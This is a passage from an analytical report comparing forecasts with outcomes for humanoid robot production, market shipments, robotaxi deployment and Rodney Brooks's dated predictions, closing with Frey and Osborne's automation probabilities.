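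*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams have already tried to game the leaderboard by volunteering to judge other models and then often not completing the evaluations assigned to them. An Elo rating also measures only how a model compares with its rivals. A model could win most of its comparisons and still fail most of its tasks, so a warehouse manager would have to find out separately how often the robot needs help.

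## Humanoid robots: production targets, market forecasts and deliveries

Manufacturers shipped between 13,000 and 18,000 humanoid robots in 2025, depending on the estimate. That was more than some market analysts had expected, but several robot companies built far fewer than their heads had promised. Analysts count every humanoid that a customer buys, including those that only dance at trade fairs, whereas the companies usually promised robots that would do useful work.

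### Tesla's dates for Optimus

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has repeatedly given dates for selling the company's Optimus robot to outside customers. In April 2024 he told investors that "we may be able to sell it externally by the end of next year", but called his dates "just guesses", according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Optimus Could Launch in 2025*. In July 2024 he said he hoped for high production for other companies in 2026, Electrek reports. On the January 2025 earnings call he made a "very rough guess" of the second half of 2026, according to the transcript in *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus* (Steiner, 2025).

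In January 2026, Musk told the World Economic Forum in Davos that Tesla would probably sell Optimus to the public by the end of 2027 (The Irish Times, *Tesla to sell Optimus robots to public next year, Elon Musk says*, 2026). In October, he gave about the same date for deliveries to companies (Lambert, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, 2026).

| Said in | Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
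|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Useful tasks in Tesla's factory by the end of 2024 | No significant use as of January 2026 |
| April 2024 | Outside sales by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2025 | 10,000 robots planned for 2025, several thousand expected | Probably a few hundred at most |
| January 2025 | Outside deliveries in the second half of 2026 | Postponed to about the end of 2027 |
| January 2026 | Production starts before the end of 2026 | Met |
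| January 2026 | Sales to the public by the end of 2027 | Open |
| October 2026 | Deliveries to companies around the end of 2027 | Open |
| October 2026 | 20,000 robots a week, in a year or more | Open |

In the 30 months from April 2024 to October 2026, the date for outside sales moved 24 months later, a slippage of 0.8 months of delay per month that passed. At that rate, the 14 months that remained in October 2026 would take about six years, and the first outside customer would receive a robot in late 2032. If we measure from the January 2025 forecast and take it to mean December 2026, slippage is 0.57 and the first delivery would come in the summer of 2029. Both dates are rough because they rest on a few heavily hedged statements.

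Musk gave the same date in January and October 2026, but for different customers. At Davos in January, he described a robot that members of the public could ask to do almost anything. In October, he described robots for companies with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs. The October target is easier because a company can keep a robot in a supervised area and give it one task.

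### How many robots Tesla has built

Tesla has not published a production count for 2025. The London consultancy Omdia estimated that Tesla shipped about 150 humanoids that year, according to the South China Morning Post, while China Daily (2026) reports Omdia's range for Tesla and several other makers as 150 to 500 each. Five hundred robots would be 5% of Tesla's plan. These figures may exclude robots that Tesla kept, but Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) found no evidence that the company had built even hundreds.

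Tesla's production grew from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred a week in August, according to a report by The Information summarised in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). If Tesla built 300 to 500 a week from August to December, it would make about 6,600 to 11,000 robots in those five months, roughly the number it had planned for the whole of 2025. This estimate depends on one press report, and Tesla's October results gave no figures for output, orders or sales, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026).

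Most of these robots stay at Tesla for testing, training and data collection. The ones in its factories perform specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. Tesla told shareholders in October that the robots were its first of "production quality" and that the manufacturing process was suitable for a commercial product, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. This claim is more about the process than the robot. Lambert had reported in September that Tesla was not building the version it planned to sell, which still had to pass stricter durability and reliability tests.

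In October Musk named the problems that Tesla had to solve before it could deliver robots. The hands are the hardest part of the hardware, because the fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but survive constant wear without healing as skin does. The whole robot must also last longer than a month. It can't yet handle open-ended tasks, which don't follow a fixed sequence of instructions, according to iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana*. Musk expected to solve these problems and make the first deliveries by about the end of 2027, so his schedule leaves little room for delay.

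For the open-ended tasks, Tesla plans an "Optimus Academy" in which 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise and record data. Building them would take 10 to 20 weeks at 1,000 robots a week, the rate that managers reportedly hoped to exceed by the end of 2026. Even 20,000 robots working around the clock would then need five years to close the 100,000-year data gap described by Ken Goldberg, though that gap is only a rough measure of how much data robots need.

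### From hundreds a week to 20,000

ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports a target of 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027. Musk was less definite on the earnings call, saying it would take at least a year and possibly longer. Output would have to double every 2.8 months to go from 1,000 a week at the start of 2027 to 20,000 at the end. At that constant growth rate, Tesla would build about 330,000 robots during the year.

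That total falls within the 100,000 to 500,000 robots that most Wall Street analysts expected for 2027, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027*. The same article reports that Musk thought Tesla could make as many as a million that year, which is hard to reconcile with his October schedule. Musk also told investors not to expect large-scale sales in 2027, 易 reports. If Tesla built that many robots without large-scale sales, it would have to use most of them itself or store them. It also has little reason to build hundreds of thousands before it has fixed the hands.

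Musk expects production to follow an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a plateau. This curve describes successful products well, but it doesn't predict when the steep part will begin. In January 2025 he hoped to multiply production by ten every year, or by five in a less favorable case. Even at five times a year, he said, Tesla would be making 100 million robots a year before long. Starting from the 10,000 planned for 2025, that would take just under six years. But Tesla did not reach 10,000 that year, and when a forecast multiplies production annually, a starting figure that is too high makes every later year's figure too high by the same proportion.

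### Analysts' forecasts and counted shipments

Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the market-research firm IDC counted nearly 18,000, about six times its figure for 2024. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a humanoid, since some robots with a human-like upper body move on wheels and some are half the height of a person. Counts for individual companies also differ. Omdia estimated that the Chinese maker Unitree shipped 4,200, while a person with knowledge of the matter told the South China Morning Post that it had shipped more than 5,500, even excluding wheeled models.

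In July 2024, Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* had forecast much slower growth, with 38,000 shipments in 2030. By Omdia's own count, manufacturers passed the 2027 figure two years early. Bank of America's forecast of 18,000 for 2025 was more accurate, matching IDC's count and exceeding Omdia's by 38%. But the bank published it during 2025, when much more information was available.

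The investment bank Morgan Stanley expected sales of about 28,000 humanoid robots in China in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That forecast now looks too low. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports that the research firm Smart Analytics Global estimated worldwide shipments of 19,100 in the first half of the year, with Chinese customers accounting for more than 85% of demand, or about 16,000 robots. The firm expected nearly 60,000 shipments worldwide for the full year, which would require more than twice as many in the second half as in the first.

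The table compares forecasts of world shipments in 2030. The last column shows the annual growth each forecast requires if shipments reach 60,000 in 2026. The IDC figure comes from IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026).

| Forecast for 2030 | Robots | Growth needed per year after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia, July 2024 | 38,000 | Shipments would have to fall |
| Goldman Sachs, early 2024 | 250,000 | 43% |
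| IDC, April 2026 | More than 510,000 | 71% |
| Bank of America, 2025 | 1 million | 102% |

Omdia's old forecast is almost certainly too low. Shipments would more than triple between 2025 and 2026 even from IDC's higher count, so the other three forecasts all assume that growth slows sharply. They may still be too high, because a small market can triple when laboratories, schools and event organisers each buy a robot or two, then stall once they have them.

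Omdia has since raised its forecast and now says annual shipments could pass a million by the early 2030s. Analysts who raise their forecasts after a good year may just be extrapolating that year's growth, so their new forecasts are not necessarily more accurate. Tesla's target is higher still, and its Fremont line alone would make about twice as many robots a year as IDC expects the whole world to ship in 2030.

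### Who bought the robots

Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025* gives IDC's list of six main uses: entertainment, scientific research, data collection, guided services, manufacturing and warehousing. Only the last two are the industrial work that companies usually promise. Robots bought for data collection record movements, often to train other robots. These are real sales, but they are closer to research spending than to replacing workers.

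AgiBot, which shipped the most robots in 2025, and UBTech focus on commercial and industrial customers, while much of Unitree's market is research, education and consumers. Companies that focus on industry may still sell many robots for trials. AgiBot was the largest supplier in five of the six use categories in IDC's data, so its sales can't all have been for factory work.

IDC estimated humanoid robot revenue at about $440 million for 2025, or roughly $24,000 per robot. Factories installed more than 600,000 conventional industrial robots that year, over 30 times the number of humanoids IDC counted.

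Early analysts underestimated how many humanoids customers would buy, but not necessarily how much work the robots would do. Goldman Sachs expected almost all of the 250,000 robots in its 2030 forecast to go to industry. If shipments reach 250,000 because of demand from entertainment and research, the bank's total will be correct even though it misjudged who would buy the robots. Scoring the more important part of the forecast would require a count of paid work hours, which shipment totals don't include.

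### Promises by Figure and 1X

Brett Adcock, the founder of the American company Figure, said in early 2025 that it had the potential to ship 100,000 robots over four years. Omdia estimates that Figure shipped about 150 in 2025, so it would have to average more than 33,000 a year over the remaining three years to reach that total. The first production line that Figure announced had a capacity of 12,000 a year, or 36,000 over those three years if it ran at full output from the start of 2026.

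Adcock's forecast hasn't failed yet, because he spoke of potential and the four years end in early 2029. Production also tends to grow most late in such a period. But Figure would need several more production lines, and customers for the robots they make. One of the few deployments with a published size, at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, has 40 of Figure's newer robots.

Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, told TechCrunch in March 2025 that the company would begin testing its robot in "a few hundred to a few thousand" homes by the end of the year. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO and promised the first deliveries for 2026. Omdia's 2025 market shares, which Robotics and Automation News (2026) reproduces, include every maker with a notable share down to Tesla at 1%, or about 130 robots, but not 1X. 1X therefore probably tested its robot in fewer than a few hundred homes that year, unless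 Omdia left out robots that 1X lent to testers.

1X's move from tests of NEO in 2025 to sales in 2026 is not simply a delay, because the product also changes. A buyer who pays $20,000 expects the robot to do the housework, while a tester expects failures and may get it free. But deliveries in 2026 would not show that NEO can run a household, because 1X employees can still steer it.

### Why robots spread more slowly than software

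A company that improves a software agent can offer the new version to every customer the same day. A robot maker has to manufacture each additional robot, though it can send new software to its existing robots just as quickly, and this may be how humanoids eventually improve fastest.

Optimus has about 10,000 parts. The production line stops if any one is missing, so the weakest supplier determines how fast Tesla can build. If each part had a 99.99% chance of being in stock when the line needed it, independently of the others, all 10,000 would be there only 37% of the time (0.9999^10,000). With a 99.999% chance for each part, that rises to 90%. Manufacturers keep spare stock to avoid this, but that is difficult while engineers are still redesigning the parts. At 20,000 robots a week, Tesla would need at least 200 million parts a week.

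Car makers can buy most of their parts from established suppliers. Musk said in January 2025 that Tesla tried to do the same for its humanoid, Optimus, but found no existing motors, actuators (the units that move the joints) or sensors that worked in a humanoid at any price. A year later, according to Fortune (2026), he wrote that production grows more slowly the more new parts and steps a product has, and that almost everything in Optimus was new. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla called Optimus the hardest product it has had to scale up, because humanoids have no supply chain of their own.

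Some materials are also hard to get. The compact, powerful motors in a humanoid's joints usually contain rare-earth magnets, most of which come from China. In April 2025 Musk said that Chinese export controls on these magnets had affected Optimus production and that Tesla was seeking a licence. The controls favour Chinese makers, who accounted for more than 97% of shipments in the first half of 2026.

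Safety rules add another delay. Cutting the power makes most industrial robots safe, but a humanoid that balances on two legs falls over when it loses power and may land on someone nearby. The International Organization for Standardization has therefore been developing a separate safety standard for robots that have to balance actively. Until customers can rely on such a standard, many will keep humanoids behind barriers, as BMW did, which removes much of the advantage of a robot meant to fit into workplaces built for people.

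Finally, companies have to pay for factories before they can sell any robots, and for robots before the robots do any work. Musk expects Optimus to cost less than $20,000 to make once Tesla builds more than a million a year, but to reach that volume Tesla would first have to sell many robots at higher prices or at a loss. Buying a robot is also riskier for a firm than subscribing to software, because it can cancel a subscription after a month but would be left owning a robot that turned out to be useless.

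### How long a million robots a year would take

At 20,000 robots a week, Tesla would make 1.04 million a year. The United States has about 7 million labourers and people who move materials by hand. If each robot replaced one of them, and Tesla sold all its robots in the United States, it would need 6.7 years to make enough. If Tesla reached the full rate at the end of 2027, it would make about 3.1 million more robots by the end of 2030, less than half the number needed.

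These figures assume that a robot does as much work as one employee. A robot running 20 hours a day, every day, would do roughly that much at a third of a person's speed. At a tenth of a person's speed, replacing 7 million people would take 20 million robots, or 19 years of production.

Durability matters as much as speed. Once old robots wear out as fast as new ones leave the factory, the number in use stops growing:

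robots in use = robots made per year × lifetime in years

If a robot lasted 20,000 working hours, it would wear out after about 2.7 years on that schedule, and the factory could keep at most about 2.9 million in use. If it lasted a month, the limit would be about 87,000. The wear that Musk described therefore affects how many workers the factory's robots can replace, as well as how much customers pay for repairs.

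Tesla plans a much larger factory in Texas with a long-term capacity of 10 million robots a year, enough to make 7 million in just over eight months. Other companies will build robots too. But Tesla was still constructing the Texas plant in October 2026, and planned capacity has not predicted output well. Even if enough robots were built, employers would have to pay $175 billion for 7 million of them at $25,000 each. If the machine is only a fifth of the cost of deployment, as Ani Kelkar of McKinsey estimates, the total would be $875 billion.

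Tesla would also need customers for that many robots. The agreement between the logistics company GXO and Apptronik covers up to 1,000 robots over four years. A line making 20,000 a week would produce 1,000 in about eight hours, so Tesla would need more than a thousand orders of that size every year. In January 2025 Musk said that "demand will not be a problem even at a high price". He may be right if the robot can do most manual jobs, but nobody has tested this demand yet.

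### Forecasts for 2028 to 2030

Gartner is much less optimistic about demand from industry. In January 2026 it forecast that by 2028 fewer than 100 companies would take humanoids beyond trials for manufacturing and supply-chain work, and fewer than 20 would use them in production. The forecast counts companies, not robots, but if Tesla were selling a million robots a year to industry, 20 companies would have to buy an average of 50,000 each. Gartner's forecast and Musk's target could both come true only if a few giant firms, households or Tesla itself took nearly all the robots.

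Scoring Gartner's forecast will require a definition of "production". Agility Robotics' Digit already moves containers at nine customer sites, and other makers have robots in car and battery plants. The limit of 20 companies could be too low if any paid, regular task counts, but it could easily hold if the robots must do the work at a profit and without extra staff.

The consultancy Bain expects steady growth until 2030 and much faster growth afterwards. It also says that humanoids will take on "a meaningful share of physical jobs" within three to five years, which is hard to reconcile with slower growth before 2030 unless a small share counts as meaningful. It still advises clients that it is too soon for most companies to invest significant capital. The market projections it cites for 2035 range from $38 billion to more than $200 billion.

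Forecasters on Metaculus were more confident about price. In July 2026, 112 of them gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030, according to *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*. The price is the easiest condition to meet, since some humanoids already cost less than that, though NEO, at exactly $20,000, would not meet it.

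The other conditions are more ambiguous. A robot might count as general-purpose if it can attempt many household jobs, or only if it does them well. "Learning from video" could mean that an owner shows the robot a clip of a new task and it copies the movement, which would be a considerable advance. It could also mean that the maker trained the robot on videos before selling it, as Figure already does with videos of people. The question doesn't specify a success rate, speed or number of robots sold, and it doesn't require a humanoid. Metaculus lists uncertainty about the resolution criteria among the factors that make a positive answer more likely.

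The 74% is therefore mostly a forecast that someone will sell such a robot. The question could still resolve positively if a company offers a $15,000 robot in 2029 that learns to fold towels from a video but folds half of them incorrectly.

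## Self-driving cars and Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

Robotaxis carry paying passengers without a driver in the car. Companies have been predicting arrival dates for them for longer than for humanoid robots, and most of those dates have passed, so we can compare the predictions with what happened. We can do the same for Rodney Brooks, who published his own dates in 2018 because he thought the companies' dates were far too early.

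### What the companies promised

In December 2015 Elon Musk told Fortune magazine that Tesla would have complete autonomy in "approximately two years". In August 2016 Ford said it would have a high-volume, fully autonomous car "in commercial operation in 2021" for a ride service. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure".

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
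|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2015: complete autonomy | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Ford, August 2016: autonomous cars in a ride service, in high volume | 2021 | Never launched; Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| Musk, October 2016: a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| General Motors, November 2017: robotaxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in June 2022 |
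| Waymo, March 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025; about 70,000 paid trips a day in 2026 |
| Musk, April 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | About 1,300 in Texas in November 2026 |

General Motors came closest to its date, but its subsidiary Cruise at first offered rides only at night and in part of San Francisco. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024.

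Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened the first paid driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. That was almost five years after Musk's first forecast in the table, and three years after Waymo began running cars there with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo served three cities at the end of 2024, five at the end of 2025 and about ten by the summer of 2026, almost six years after the Phoenix service opened.

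*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 forecasts that executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks found that none had come true, even late. A more lenient scorer would probably say that some came true late, because Brooks doesn't count a service as driverless if people help the cars remotely.

### Waymo in December 2026

Waymo reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 2026, compared with about 50,000 in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Rides therefore doubled about every seven months. UA.News counts 15 Waymo markets, as does Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Aguilar Prieto (2026) counts 13 in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, probably because some counts combine neighbouring areas.

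Waymo doesn't currently carry passengers on freeways. The company began freeway rides in California in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Then, on 5 November, three cars entered a closed work zone near Burlingame. The next day another car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

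Other rare situations have caused similar trouble. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists a recall of about 3,000 cars after some passed stopped school buses with flashing lights, a pause in Georgia and Texas after cars entered flooded streets, and a recall of nearly 3,900 cars over the construction zones.

These failures can occur even when a company's average safety record is good. Waymo claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars. But an average over millions of ordinary miles is little evidence of how a car will behave around workers in a closed lane.

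*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave a record 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September, but that almost half of the miles it drives there carry no passenger. Each paid mile must therefore cover the cost of almost two, so the business has further to go than the number of rides suggests.

### Zoox and Tesla

Amazon's Zoox uses vehicles without a steering wheel. At the start of 2026 it offered free rides in small areas of Las Vegas and San Francisco to people who had applied. By July it had enlarged its San Francisco area, but Brooks still considered it "not really available to the public".

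Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of every car. In September 2026 it began paid rides in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, more than five and a half years after Musk's deadline of the end of 2020 for a million robotaxis. According to International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026), about 573 Cybercabs were on the road in Austin by late November, and Tesla's service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida. In the San Francisco Bay Area, its cars still carried a safety supervisor. The Standard's *Tesla aims to sell Cybercab robotaxis by end of year* (2026) reports that some of the Model Ys in the network had safety monitors in October, so the list of cities overstates how much of the service ran without staff.

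The Cybercab is not allowed to drive late at night. American safety rules still require manual controls, and a day after the launch the federal regulator opened an investigation into how Tesla had certified the car. In November Tesla began selling Cybercabs to invited customers, with the first deliveries planned for December. Owners can use them only within Tesla's service areas and can't earn money with them, although in 2019 Musk promised Tesla owners that their cars would work as taxis.

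### When people help from a distance

Waymo's cars drive themselves, but people help them in three ways. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote staff look at camera images and tell a car what to do, for example to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers, paid around $20 a job, go out to shut doors that passengers left open. Self-driving car companies don't publish how often their cars need remote advice, but Brooks reports a common belief that they need it every few miles.

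With remote advice, unlike remote driving, the car still steers and brakes itself. But the advice costs money, and demand for it can rise suddenly. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first sent a request for a person to confirm. The requests piled up, and the waiting cars blocked intersections.

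Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars that each need one minute of help an hour. On average, 17 people are helping them at any moment. If a power cut raises the need to ten minutes an hour, the company needs 167. It must either employ people who are idle most of the time or accept that many of its cars will sometimes be stuck at once. Waymo chose to change its software so that its cars ask for help less often. Brooks calls the rate of human intervention the key metric for robotaxis because it will determine whether they make a profit.

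### Brooks's method and results

Brooks published his predictions on 1 January 2018. He used NET ("no earlier than") and BY dates, and NIML ("not in my lifetime") for anything he did not expect before 2050, when he will have just turned 95. His dates for self-driving cars refer to "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations.

Brooks set the dates by asking how much of each technology already existed. Electric cars reuse a century of work on brakes, windows and seats, so he expected them to spread fairly soon. He thought a technology that existed only as a prototype was a long way off, and one that nobody had shown in a laboratory was much further away.

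| Milestone | Forecast in 2018 | Brooks's verdict by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis in 10 major American cities | NET 2025 | Right |
| Robotaxis in 50 of the 100 biggest | NET 2028 | Right, called early |
| Robotaxi in one major city that stops anywhere | NET 2032 | Open |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | Right, called early |
| Robot that carries a parcel from the van into the house | Demonstration NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | Right, the second date called early |
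| Robot that gets around almost any American home | Demonstration NET 2026 | Right |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |

Brooks judged that no robot could yet reliably do any of the tasks he had in mind for helping elderly people, such as getting someone out of bed or onto a toilet. A robot doing these tasks has to support a person's weight and respond to the force of their grip, and he thinks today's robots lack the force sensing and control to do that. He had expected ageing populations in rich countries to attract more funding for this research, but they did not.

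Brooks knew of no robot that could climb unfamiliar steps, open an unfamiliar door and put a package down inside. He now doubts that anyone will demonstrate this before 2030. Food-delivery robots are the closest thing on the streets, and they still need one person to load them, the customer to unload them and a remote operator to handle problems.

Brooks reports that robot hands with fingers have progressed slowly, but suction grippers have improved a lot and can pick objects from a jumbled pile. The suction cup bends to fit the object, so the robot needs less precise control.

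Brooks thought his dates for the sale of such home robots, 2030 and 2035, were in danger because nobody had shown a robot coping with clutter and even a single step. He complained that the "homes" in company videos were film sets. Figure's September test in 30 unfamiliar homes partly addresses that complaint, but it covered three household jobs and did not measure whether a robot can get around the whole house.

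### What he missed

In 2018, Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from research that was already public. Large language models fit both conditions, since the paper behind them appeared in 2017, but he had no idea that they would be the next big thing. In January 2026 he wrote, "Did I see LLMs coming? No and yes." His forecast was right about how quickly research becomes popular, but it didn't help anyone predict which jobs AI would affect.

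Brooks was too optimistic about conversation. He expected agents that remember long-term context to be in use by 2025, but he still considers the problem unsolved because a model's working memory is not a lasting record of its past interactions.

The surprise Brooks stresses most is SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. The total grew by over a third every year, which he calls very fast for any complex technology. About half the launches carried SpaceX's own cargo, so the company didn't have to wait for customers. Tesla could similarly use Optimus robots in its own factories, but Falcon 9 already worked when its growth began.

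The Cybercab is a more recent miss. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla's cars without steering wheels were "years away from any realistic deployment". Tesla was selling rides in them eight months later. Brooks did not define "realistic deployment", though he could reply that a few hundred cars with limited hours and an open federal investigation do not qualify.

### Predictions to 2036

In March 2025 Brooks added five predictions that run to 1 January 2036. One is that the dexterity of robots in actual use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands" throughout that period. He also expects walking humanoids to stay too dangerous to work close to people unless someone invents new mechanical systems for them. He argues that the danger grows roughly with the cube of a robot's weight. By that rule, halving the weight would cut the danger to an eighth, but light robots can't carry much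 or hold up an elderly person.

Brooks predicts that useful language models will be able to identify which data led to an answer, and that companies will compete on the mechanisms that keep models within limits. He cites coding assistants as an early example and says they have made real progress in a narrow field.

These predictions are harder to score than those of 2018. Brooks says dexterity may "improve markedly" by 2036 and still be pathetic, so robots could take over much factory work without proving him wrong. His prediction about self-driving cars is easier to test. He named Waymo and Zoox as the companies that will decide whether robotaxis succeed in the United States and added, "No one else matters." By November 2026, Tesla's service covered far more cities than Zoox's had in the summer.

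### Testing his record

Brooks's dates are somewhat informative because they contradicted companies' forecasts, although a distant "no earlier than" date is hard to get wrong. Ford and General Motors promised large services by 2021, while Brooks predicted that services would reach ten cities no earlier than 2025. Waymo reached ten in 2026, with remote human helpers, about a year after his earliest date.

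His NET 2025 date for a demonstration of delivery into the house also counts as right, but by his own current estimate it was at least five years too early. Brooks acknowledged this weakness of the method in an early scorecard, where he wrote that he might use a separate colour for NET dates that counted as right even though the event still hadn't happened years later. He had already done so for one self-driving forecast.

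Brooks also grades his own predictions, but he publishes them with his reasons and has promised to review them every year until 2050, so anyone can check his grading. The one discrepancy found is in the date for the first driverless taxi service with fixed stops in a major city. The 2018 post gives no earlier than 2022, but his later tables give no earlier than 2021, even though he writes that he has not changed the dates. This is probably a copying mistake, and it does not affect the result under his definition of driverless.

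That definition matters much more. In January 2025, Brooks wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted would arrive no earlier than 2032. He did not mark the forecast wrong, for two reasons. The industry had promised cars that needed no human help, but Waymo's cars get help from people. They also don't stop wherever the passenger wants. One evening in summer 2026, a Waymo dropped him off somewhere other than his house after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

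Both reasons are fair, and in 2018 he had warned that people would claim his milestones early. But in July 2026 he relaxed the definition for the 50-city forecast by accepting services with remote helpers. If he applied the relaxed rule to every forecast, the NET 2032 date would be about eight years too late, unless the services' stopping places still fail to meet that forecast's terms. The first driverless taxi service would also have arrived before his date if the suburbs of Phoenix count as a major city. If he applied the strict rule everywhere, no taxi service would count as driverless yet, and the 50-city forecast would not be proved wrong for years.

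Brooks defends the early verdicts by saying that most of the ten years have passed with no visible progress on elderly care or delivery. On the 50-city prediction, he argued that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo instead tripled to 15 markets, so it needs to grow by a factor of 3.3 to reach 50, and tripling again would bring it to 45.

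Brooks is still likely to be right, but he decided 18 months earlier than he needed to, and the result could depend on how he counts. The forecast covers the 100 biggest cities, and one Waymo market can include several of them, as the Bay Area includes San Francisco and San Jose. Cities served by other companies count too.

### Why wide service took so long

Brooks first saw a talk about a self-driving car in 1987. That year, a van built by Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich drove 20 km on a public motorway at 90 km/h, carrying people who kept their hands off the controls. Brooks wrote in 2018 that researchers had worked mostly on the driving itself over the previous 30 years, and hardly at all on picking people up, dropping them off or dealing with police and tow trucks. A taxi company has to handle all of these tasks, even though a demonstration can omit them.

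It also takes many miles to show that a car is safe. In the United States, a little over one person dies in traffic per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. A single car driving 200 miles a day would take about 4,100 years to cover that distance, and a fleet of 4,000 would take just over a year. A company would therefore have to run a large fleet before it could prove its cars safe by this standard. In practice, regulators accept weaker evidence, such as rates of injury, and step in when something goes wrong.

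Each new city requires additional work. Lyft, which looks after Waymo's cars in Nashville, opened a large depot there to service them. Sriram reports in *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* that Lyft's finance chief, Michael Brous, expects robotaxis to take "a long time" to scale because of hardware, regulation, daily operations and public hostility to AI.

### Would factory robots be faster?

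Several of these obstacles are smaller in a factory. When a robot drops a part behind a barrier, it damages the part, and a worker can restart the robot. The owner can fix the lighting, mark the floor and keep the public out. Testing is also quicker, since about a day is enough to show that a picking robot's failure rate is below one in 4,000. Brooks reports that the mobile warehouse robots made by his company Robust.AI have no remote operators, because anyone nearby can take hold of a robot and redirect it. One Sawyer, a robot arm made by his previous company, ran for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory, or about 17 years of full-time work for a person.

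Driving is also easier to automate than humanoid factory work for other reasons. A driving program controls steering, power and brakes, while a humanoid's program must control around 80 joints, by Brooks's estimate. Most factory work requires touching objects with the right force, whereas a car has to avoid hitting them. Waymo could also install its system in Jaguars that already worked and sell rides to people who already took taxis. Roads follow similar rules across the country, but every factory has its own parts and layout, so a robot that works in one may need new training for the next.

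Waymo took nine years to go from its first car with an empty driver's seat to operating in ten cities. A robot that does one job in a closed area will therefore probably take less time, and a humanoid meant to do any job in any factory may take more. Homes are more like roads than like factories, because nobody controls the setting and children and pets are nearby, although most household mistakes do less harm than a crash. Home robots also already use remote operators. Unless forecasters state how many minutes of help per hour they allow, they will disagree about what counts as "autonomous", just as Brooks and Waymo's admirers disagree about what counts as "driverless".

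## What forecasters say when asked about both kinds of work

A software executive and a roboticist may give different dates because their technologies differ, or because one is more optimistic. The comparison is fairer when the same people, or a single method, cover both kinds of work. In 2013, one such comparison put the automation of warehouse labour far ahead of that of software development. More recent comparisons put screen work first, mostly by a few years.

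### Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, an economist and a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, published *The Future of Employment* in 2013. With other researchers, they first judged by hand whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They trained a statistical model on those verdicts, using nine features of a job such as how much finger dexterity, originality or persuasion it requires. The model then gave each of 702 American occupations a probability of automation. Their appendix includes these:

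| Occupation | Probability of automation |
|---|---|
| Software developers, applications | 4% |
| Software developers, systems software | 13% |
| Computer programmers | 48% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79% |
| Labourers who move freight and stock by hand | 85% |

By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at Anthropic, while warehouse robots mostly carry containers or pick items in closed areas. Anyone who read Frey and Osborne's estimates as an order of events would have expected robots to replace warehouse labourers long before AI wrote software, and that order looks wrong. Frey and Osborne treated dexterity as an obstacle to automation, but they also counted originality and social skill, which protect developers more than labourers.

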